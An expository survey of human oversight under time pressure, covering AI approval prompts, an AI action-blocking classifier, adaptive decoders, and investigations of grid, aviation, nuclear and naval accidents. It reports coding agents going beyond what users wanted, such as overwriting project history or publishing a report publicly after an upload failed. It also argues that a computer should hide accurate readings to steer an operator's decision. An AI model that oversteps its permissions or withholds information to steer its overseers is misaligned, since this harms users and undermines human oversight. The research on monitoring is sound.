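Suppose a computer estimates an 80 per cent chance of a leak, but the controller, going by the screen, estimates only 20 per cent. Closing a valve scores 100 if there is a leak and 60 if there is not. Waiting scores 0 if there is a leak and 100 if there is not. The controller's estimate gives waiting an expected score of 80 and closing the valve 68, so the controller waits. The computer's estimate gives waiting 20 and closing the valve 92. Showing a pressure graph that persuades the controller to close the valve would therefore raise the computer's expected score by 72 points. If the graph takes five seconds to read and each second of delay lowers the score by 4 points, the net gain is 52. A second graph that only confirmed the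 leak would lower the score by another 20 points without changing the decision, so the computer should hide it.

The calculation gives a clear reason to omit information that is accurate and relevant. However, the paper presents a method and does not report a controlled trial of flight controllers with and without it. The method also depends on the computer having a good model of the fault. If the model does not include the real fault, the computer may hide the only reading that would reveal it. Ecological displays avoid that danger but leave more for the operator to read. Horvitz and Barry's approach is therefore safer for known faults under severe time pressure, provided the operator can still call up the hidden readings.

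### One command at a time

An approval prompt lets the person reply only yes or no. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

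Most commands are safe, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the command did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic *classifier*, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. The published totals and overlaps give this breakdown.

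| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Letting people as well as the classifier stop commands would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot, treating the two checks as independent would overstate their combined protection.

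Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who approve quickly and would have blocked fewer dangerous commands from the start. Fatigue also cannot fully explain the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

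Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it can run for longer without interruption. The company reports that business users of the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers were working on someone else's project, and programmers protecting their own files might check more carefully. The study also gives only the share of dangerous commands caught, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier tests, however, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. The gap between 14 and 89 per cent is large enough that these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for obvious dangers.

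The classifier did less well on dangers that were harder to judge. In the earlier tests it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so there is reason to ask them about the purpose of an action even if they are poor at spotting dangerous commands.

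Anthropic's data from real use support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in automatic mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, which is the escape route Miller described. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

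### Reviewing plans instead

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual commands. Information theory offers one way to compare these decisions. In *What Is Information Theory?*, a chapter of *Information Storage and Neural Control* (Fields and Abbott, 1963), Saltzberg points out that asking an audience made up almost entirely of doctors "Are you a doctor?" yields much less than one bit per answer, because nearly everyone says yes. The same formula gives an average of about 0.19 bits for a reply to a command prompt and about 0.96 for a reply to a plan. By this measure, users influence the agent about five times as much with each decision on a plan as with each decision on a command.

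Reviewing a plan is also a more suitable task for a person than approving commands one at a time. Spending five seconds on each of 100 commands takes more than eight minutes in total, but five seconds is too short to work out what a command is for. In a single eight-minute sitting, the same person could read a plan, compare it with what they wanted and ask for changes. The agent has not started work yet, so the reader does not have to keep up with it.

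The 39 per cent figure does not measure how often people detect dangerous plans, because they may also reject a plan for omitting a feature or for its style, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps to see whether users noticed them. A sound plan can also lead to a dangerous command later. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. A plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned that. The evidence favours having people judge purpose and scope, with an automatic check on each command, but a direct comparison would require planting errors in both plans and commands.

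Reviewers seem to want a larger part in deciding what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists in four workshops to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded these preferences but did not show that either approach would catch more errors.

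### Decoders that learn too fast

An interface can also convey more of a person's intention to a machine by adapting to that person. In a muscle-controlled interface, electrodes detect electrical activity in the arm and a program called a *decoder* translates it into movement on a screen. The decoder learns to interpret these signals while the user learns which contractions work, so each is adjusting to the other as the other changes.

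Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Computational framework to predict and shape human–machine interactions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Fourteen people wore 64 electrodes on the forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target through 16 five-minute trials. About every 20 seconds, the program calculated the decoder that would have worked best on the preceding data and moved part of the way towards it:

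new decoder = *α* × old decoder + (1 − *α*) × best decoder for the last 20 seconds.

The slow decoder (*α* = 0.75) moved a quarter of the way at each update, and the fast decoder (*α* = 0.25) moved three-quarters. After three updates, or about a minute, the slow decoder kept 42 per cent of its original settings and the fast one less than 2 per cent.

Tracking improved more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). The users' estimated control strategy changed less during trials with the fast decoder, which the researchers took as a sign that the decoder was changing too quickly for people to match. The decoder responds to what the user was doing up to 20 seconds ago, so the difficulty resembles steering with a delay. If the user corrects 60 per cent of an error while the decoder independently corrects 75 per cent of it, they overshoot by 35 per cent. In a simpler task with a computer mouse, Müller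 and colleagues had found in 2017 that performance was best when the machine's learning rate stayed within a certain range.

The poorer tracking may have another explanation. A decoder that moves most of the way towards the best fit for the last 20 seconds also fits accidental events in those seconds, such as a twitch or a brief lapse of attention. It could perform worse for that reason even if the user had stopped learning.

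Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, raises a related objection. The researchers estimated each user's strategy by fitting a straight-line relation between what was on the screen and the muscle signals. A new decoder moves the cursor differently, so the user faces different situations. If the user's real responses are not exactly linear, the fitted line can change even though the user has not. Waggoner also proves that a user whose strategy stays the same and one whose strategy varies can produce identical estimates. The objection does not undermine the finding that fast adaptation harms joint performance, but it weakens the claim that fast adaptation holds back the user's own learning. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which would help separate the user's response from the effect of the new situations.

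The experiment also varied a penalty that discouraged the decoder from strongly amplifying the user's signals. With a high penalty, the decoder did less and the users' estimated effort rose, but tracking accuracy did not differ significantly. A designer who looked only at accuracy could therefore shift work onto the user without noticing. The effort estimate comes from the same fitted relation, so Waggoner's caution applies to it too.

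The university's news report, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), describes the experiment as validating a method for designing interfaces that shape what users do. Meta, which makes a muscle-sensing wristband, funded part of the work through its research laboratory. The experiment tested fourteen people in five-minute trials, so it cannot show what happens over months of use, when users become skilled and their signals drift.

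Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, a decoder that adapts along with its user cannot outperform the best fixed decoder once the user has fully learned that fixed decoder. In practice, nobody knows the best decoder for a new user in advance, so adaptation helps find a good one. After that, continued rapid changes force the user to relearn the controls.

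## Accident investigations in power plants, grids and aircraft

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators study working crews who were responsible for lives or a country's electricity supply. Flight recorders, plant data and recorded telephone calls often show to the second how long a crew had to decide and what the instruments displayed. Investigators have more difficulty establishing what the crew understood, because they have to infer it from words and actions.

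### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply within half a minute. The voltage had risen too high, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid.

Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called *reactive power*, flows back and forth without doing any work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and coils called *shunt reactors* can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. In the minute before the first major disconnection, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this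 changed the balance of reactive power by about 100 megavars, the unit for reactive power.

Automatic protection also disconnected the plants if the voltage became too high. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants. The table is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators.

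| Time | Seconds since first major trip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | Plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Plants supplying 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Plants supplying 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |

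Three seconds later the grid collapsed. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest, some of which they had disconnected minutes earlier. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's full report found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. The model of delayed correction supports a similar conclusion. An operator who needed 30 seconds to notice the rise, choose a reactor and connect it could not control a disturbance that doubled by itself in less than about 21 seconds. The lost generation grew faster than that, tripling in 19 seconds.

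The automatic defences were fast enough, but they were designed to correct falling frequency rather than rising voltage. Frequency usually falls when a grid loses generators, so the defence plan disconnects pumps and then customers until supply and demand balance. The frequency passed all six thresholds for disconnecting customers in about a second and a half. But disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, concludes that this spread the voltage problem to the north of the country. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that the plans had worked as designed. In Ashby's terms, the automatic system lacked a response for this kind of disturbance.

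Keeping more heavy spinning generators running, a common way to gain time on a grid, would not have worked in the Iberian blackout. The generators' inertia slows changes in frequency, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

### When the Iberian window opened

The decision window was longer than these 24 seconds, because people could have detected the problem before the first plant disconnected. From 12:03, and again from 12:19, power swung back and forth across the grid. The swings pulled the voltage down at times, so operators disconnected reactors. Operators also reconnected lines and cut exports to calm the swings. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) finds that switching 11 lines helped calm them but worsened the overvoltage.

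By 12:22 the voltage was rising and operators had begun to reconnect reactors. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia that could control voltage, but it needed 90 minutes to start, so the request came much too late. They could still connect more reactors for about another ten minutes.

Little on the operators' screens showed that they needed to hurry. At 12:30 the voltages on the main network were within the Spanish limits, which allowed up to 435 kilovolts. The network voltage near Granada was only about 418 kilovolts when the plants there disconnected. Their protection responded to the voltage on the other side of a transformer, which control rooms do not generally monitor, so operators could see little of the plants' safety margins.

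The operators' actions may have made the grid harder to understand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute for the power industry, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings on a direct-current link. Software that predicts the effect of a further fault typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so its latest results may be out of date after such rapid switching. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they had predicted.

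The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and each side has a reason to blame the other. Red Eléctrica says that there was no sign at 12:00 of what followed, and that conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. EPRI replies that high voltage had already cut off a large customer at about 10:30, but the operators did not run the grid more cautiously in response. The panel found that power stations had fallen short and that reactors depended on manual switching, which partly supports both accounts. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the Spanish regulator has opened its most serious cases against both Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, as well as a nuclear operator.

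Albustami and Taha tested whether software could have warned of the danger in time. They simulated a grid of 2,000 nodes in a condition similar to Spain's and checked 74 possible events. The software flagged 46 of them, including all 33 that caused further disconnections in a full simulation. One of those was a fall in renewable output like the one that preceded the blackout. The check took 220 seconds on a single processor core, which is far too slow to run during the cascade but fast enough to finish in the ten minutes before it.

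However, the method needs information that operators often lack. In tests on four smaller grids, measurements on the main network alone were not enough to assess 98 per cent of plants. In the three grids where the worst event set off a cascade, making the plants adjust their absorption to the voltage reduced the number of disconnected plants from 11 to 2, from 4 to 0 and from 17 to 1. Fast last-minute commands to absorb more, if strong enough, prevented all the disconnections in the second and third grids. In the first, the voltage rose too quickly for any command to take effect. All these results come from simulations, which the researchers have yet to compare with field measurements.

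### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 had more time and a simpler task. On the night of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. A crew that loses its airspeed readings is supposed to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings return. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and *stalled*, meaning the air met the wings at too steep an angle for the wings to hold it up.

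The flight recorders gave France's air accident investigators, the BEA, this timeline.

| Time | Seconds since autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects; the displayed speed drops from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand display again shows a correct speed, 223 knots |
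| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | The warning stops, just after the captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot lowers the nose; soon afterwards the speeds return and the warning restarts |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died. The stall warning had stopped at the worst point of the stall because the aircraft's computers rejected measurements of the angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who judged each action by the warning would therefore have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong.

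It is uncertain whether the stall warning's behaviour misled the crew. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither pilot mentioned the warning, and the aircraft had no direct display of the angle of the airflow. The warning had also sounded for 54 seconds before it first stopped, so its later behaviour cannot explain why the crew failed to respond at the start. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, the crew may have thought the warnings were false, or may have taken the shaking of the stalled aircraft as a sign that it was flying too fast.

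The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous warning began, several times longer than most drivers in takeover experiments need to regain awareness of traffic. Their main problem was that they did not understand what had happened. The causal sequence in BEA's *Final Report* (2012) includes the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them. It is less clear how late they could still have recovered, since recovering from a deeper stall takes more height and a longer nose-down input.

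The case fits Bainbridge's argument about practice. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous season or so, but the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude after such a failure. The A330's automation normally prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft, but without reliable speeds it dropped that protection just when they needed it. The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite failure, in which software kept pushing the nose down in response to a false reading.

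### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators had about two hours to close a valve they believed was already shut. Early on the morning of 28 March 1979, a pump failure cut off the reactor's normal cooling. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

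A light in the control room went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident noted that the light did not show the valve's actual position. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut. The valve kept discharging for more than two hours (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*), and about half the reactor core melted.

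Another reading reinforced the mistake. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank where operators measured its level. The gauge showed the tank filling. The operators' training had stressed the danger of filling it completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and would have kept the core covered. The instruments gave the temperature and the pressure correctly, but none combined them to show that the water was boiling. An ecological display would make the relation between them visible.

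A shift supervisor told the commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator used to that many has little reason to check another one. A maintenance tag also covered a light that would have shown that a valve in the backup cooling system was closed, and the crew took eight minutes to discover that the system was supplying no water. Nobody established why they missed a second light, which the tag did not cover.

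More time did not correct the crew's diagnosis, because they interpreted new evidence to fit it. They attributed the high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve to a leak they already knew about. The loss of water finally stopped when a backup valve was closed. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. Accounts differ, but a newcomer would have had no earlier diagnosis to defend. Rules that give reactor operators 30 minutes before they have to act would not have helped this crew, who already had longer than that.

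### Two crews who coped

Because investigators mostly study failures, their reports can understate how well people handle emergencies. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, exploded four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines in the wing. David Evans, one of the pilots, later recalled 43 computer messages in the first minute, each with its own procedure.

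This was an alarm flood, but the aircraft could still fly. The crew entered a holding pattern near Singapore, which was as close to a safe state as they could get in the air. Australia's accident investigators found that the crew spent about 50 minutes on the initial procedures, or roughly a minute per message. Five pilots happened to be on the flight deck instead of the usual two or three, so they could divide the work. They did not follow the computer's instruction to transfer fuel, because they doubted that the damaged system could do so safely. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had stopped trying to follow every failure and asked which systems still worked. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

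On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. It came down on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. To reach a runway, the crew would have had to decide well before those three and a half minutes were up. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to measure how much time there was. In 15 usable attempts, the pilots turned for an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight of these attempts ended in a safe landing. In a further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide, and the aircraft crashed before reaching the runway.

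One delayed attempt is weak evidence of exactly when it became too late to reach a runway. But nearly half the pilots who turned immediately also failed, even though they had been briefed on what would happen. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

The checklist for a double engine failure was meant for aircraft at much greater heights, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit before reaching that step. This kept the aircraft's computers fully powered and preserved the stall protection that Air France 447 had lost, so Sullenberger could raise the nose as far as the system allowed before touching the water. The escape depended on a person choosing where to go while a machine kept the aircraft within safe limits.

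Neither crew solved the whole problem. The Qantas crew had time to work through it in order, while Sullenberger and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, ignored everything that did not affect the next three minutes. The Air France crew could also have narrowed their task, to holding the nose angle and the power, but they first had to recognise which kind of emergency they were in.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

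The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of work on Three Mile Island, that some technologies will produce such accidents however well people run them. His argument rests on two properties of these systems. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. It has *tight coupling* if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways engineers understand.

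Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system with both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires strict central rules that everyone follows at once. He also thought that added safety devices create further interactions, and that sooner or later several small failures will combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power.

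Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous technology with few serious accidents. In 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. They followed the chain of command in routine work, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could halt a landing. This shift in authority answers Perrow's claim about contradictory demands, since the same organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next.

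The reply also has weaknesses. An aircraft that fails to land on a carrier can usually go round again, so flight operations may be less tightly coupled than a reactor or a grid. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for close calls in the US nuclear forces, another organisation with a long safe record, and described a troubling number in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because if a plant runs for 40 years without disaster, a defender of the theory can say it has not run long enough.

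The President's Commission also thought that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable", but for a different reason. It blamed correctable deficiencies in training, procedures, control-room design and learning from earlier incidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault in time, but the lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

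The Iberian evidence fits the commission's view better than Perrow's. The cascade was both complex and tightly coupled, but much of the coupling came from choices such as manually switched reactors and fixed absorption. ENTSO-E says the remedies are already technically feasible, and EPRI reports that France has automated about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Perrow's warning about added safety devices still applies, since EPRI cautions that badly designed automatic switching can itself cause abnormal voltages. His theory is more useful for finding where to add slack than for predicting that no amount will be enough.

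### Rates and hindsight

Case reports cannot show how often people fail, because uneventful flights do not get full investigations. The investigators of Air France 447 also examined 13 other cases in which airliners of the same family had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and all 13 crews had kept control. The fault therefore did not have to end in a crash. But one loss among 14 cases is not a failure rate, since the investigators could use only events with enough data, and some crews may never have reported theirs.

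A long record without accidents can also hide a substantial risk. Beatriz Corredor, the president of Red Eléctrica, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had run the grid up to 300 times before with an equivalent number of plants scheduled to control voltage, according to El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026). If those occasions were comparable and none ended in a blackout, the risk each time could still plausibly have been as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a grid run this way every day would black out about once every hundred days on average. EPRI disputes that 28 April was an ordinary day, and says the number of such plants scheduled was the lowest of any day in 2025.

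Investigators also know how the accident ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them the outcome. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. This tendency is called *hindsight bias*, and it makes a warning sign look clearer than it was. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge conduct. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists reviewed accounts of medical care that differed only in how badly the patient was harmed. When the researchers changed the harm from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

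An investigator of the Iberian blackout knows that the rise in voltage after 12:22 mattered and that many other changes that morning did not. The operators had to notice it while the voltage was still within limits. Similarly, a reader of the Air France transcript knows from the first line that the aircraft will stall. An investigation is fairer if it also asks what else the operators or crew were looking at and what the same reading had meant on other days, because asking only what they missed makes every overlooked reading look like a mistake.

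The NTSB's delayed simulator run partly corrects for hindsight by allowing for time that judgments made in hindsight leave out. Evidence recorded before anyone knew the outcome can also partly correct for it. EPRI reviewed calls in which Spanish grid operators discussed a shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to bringing in more. The calls show that the operators knew about part of the problem at the time. But Endesa supplied the recordings, and only calls from ordinary days could show whether operators discussed the same problems regularly.

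## Military investigations of air defence and target selection

An air-defence crew has to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy missile, a friendly jet or an airliner, usually without seeing it. The crew may have very little time, because a ship's radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. If the radar is 16 metres above the water, it can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when the missile is about 26 kilometres away. At 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 90 seconds later, and the crew's interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile.

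Radar measures where an object is and how it is moving, but not whose it is. Crews therefore rely on *identification friend or foe* (IFF), equipment that sends a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid military code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may come from an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault on the ship. Ships and aircraft also share their positions over a data link called Link 16. Software merges all this into symbols on a screen, and the crew bases its judgements on them. Air defence crews can face too little time, a situation that is hard to understand and a faulty interface all at once.

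### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. As the jets returned to the carrier, the crew mistook two of them for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, about a minute apart. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

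The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report in December 2025. Several means of recognising the jets had failed on the same night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes IFF equipment that failed intermittently and sometimes showed stale replies. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. The watch was changing over, and the people on duty when the ship fired did not know the IFF was faulty.

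A crew that does not know its IFF equipment is faulty will treat silence from a contact as stronger evidence of a missile than it is. Suppose a crew expects one missile for every 20 friendly aircraft, and that a missile never answers an IFF query. If working equipment misses 2 per cent of friendly replies, silence raises the chance that a contact is a missile to 71 per cent. If faulty equipment misses half of them, silence raises it to only 9 per cent. The Gettysburg's crew had another reason to suspect a missile, because they believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

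The cruiser's crew might have known better if they had worked with the carrier more. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its group and took no part in planning the night's strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

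After the first shot, someone could still have protected the other jets. At about the time of that shot, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold fire. Holding fire would have carried some risk during a real attack, but the officer could have given the order without anyone identifying every contact.

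### The captain's share of the fault

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

There is a reasonable case for this finding. The investigators concluded that the information available to the captain, taken as a whole, did not support firing. They also thought he could have understood and addressed the equipment's faults and his crew's weaknesses. A captain who knows that the IFF is unreliable can demand other evidence before firing. Crew members failed to follow procedures, and either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

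But the same investigators wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's sensors and weapons. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

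The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, backup and cohesion as contributing causes but leaves out the equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems inconsistent with its own description of the faulty IFF.

More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting and many had similar equipment faults, so something about this crew or this night also mattered. The finding against the captain may well be correct, but it is less useful for preventing another shooting, because a new captain would have inherited the same IFF fault, the same lack of practice with the carrier and a watch team that did not know what was broken. The investigators also had time to weigh all the information, and they already knew that the contacts were friendly.

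### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Like the Gettysburg in The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Vincennes had Aegis, though a much earlier version. In 1988, however, the system correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

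The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives several lengths for the decision window, depending on when it starts. The ship detected the airliner about seven minutes before the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, counted 3 minutes 40 seconds from when the captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's findings, thought Rogers had less than a minute, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. The crew as a whole had time to check the aircraft's altitude repeatedly, but Rogers had far less time because he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with a gun jammed and the ship turning sharply at 30 knots.

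The first serious error came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew never received that code again but continued to label the airliner an F-14.

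The second error was a mistaken report that the aircraft was descending. A petty officer made it in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, although the screen at his own position showed the aircraft climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the readout directly in front of him. The large displays that the senior officers shared could not show altitude.

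Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, which they called *scenario fulfilment*. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had called out the aircraft's decreasing distance in miles and others had taken the numbers for thousands of feet. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet would then seem to be at 9,000 feet and descending. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect an attack are more likely to mishear in this way. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying ways to show on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

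The senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the machine's data. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield would still have been approaching without answering warnings. He thought Rogers had every right to suspect it until someone proved otherwise.

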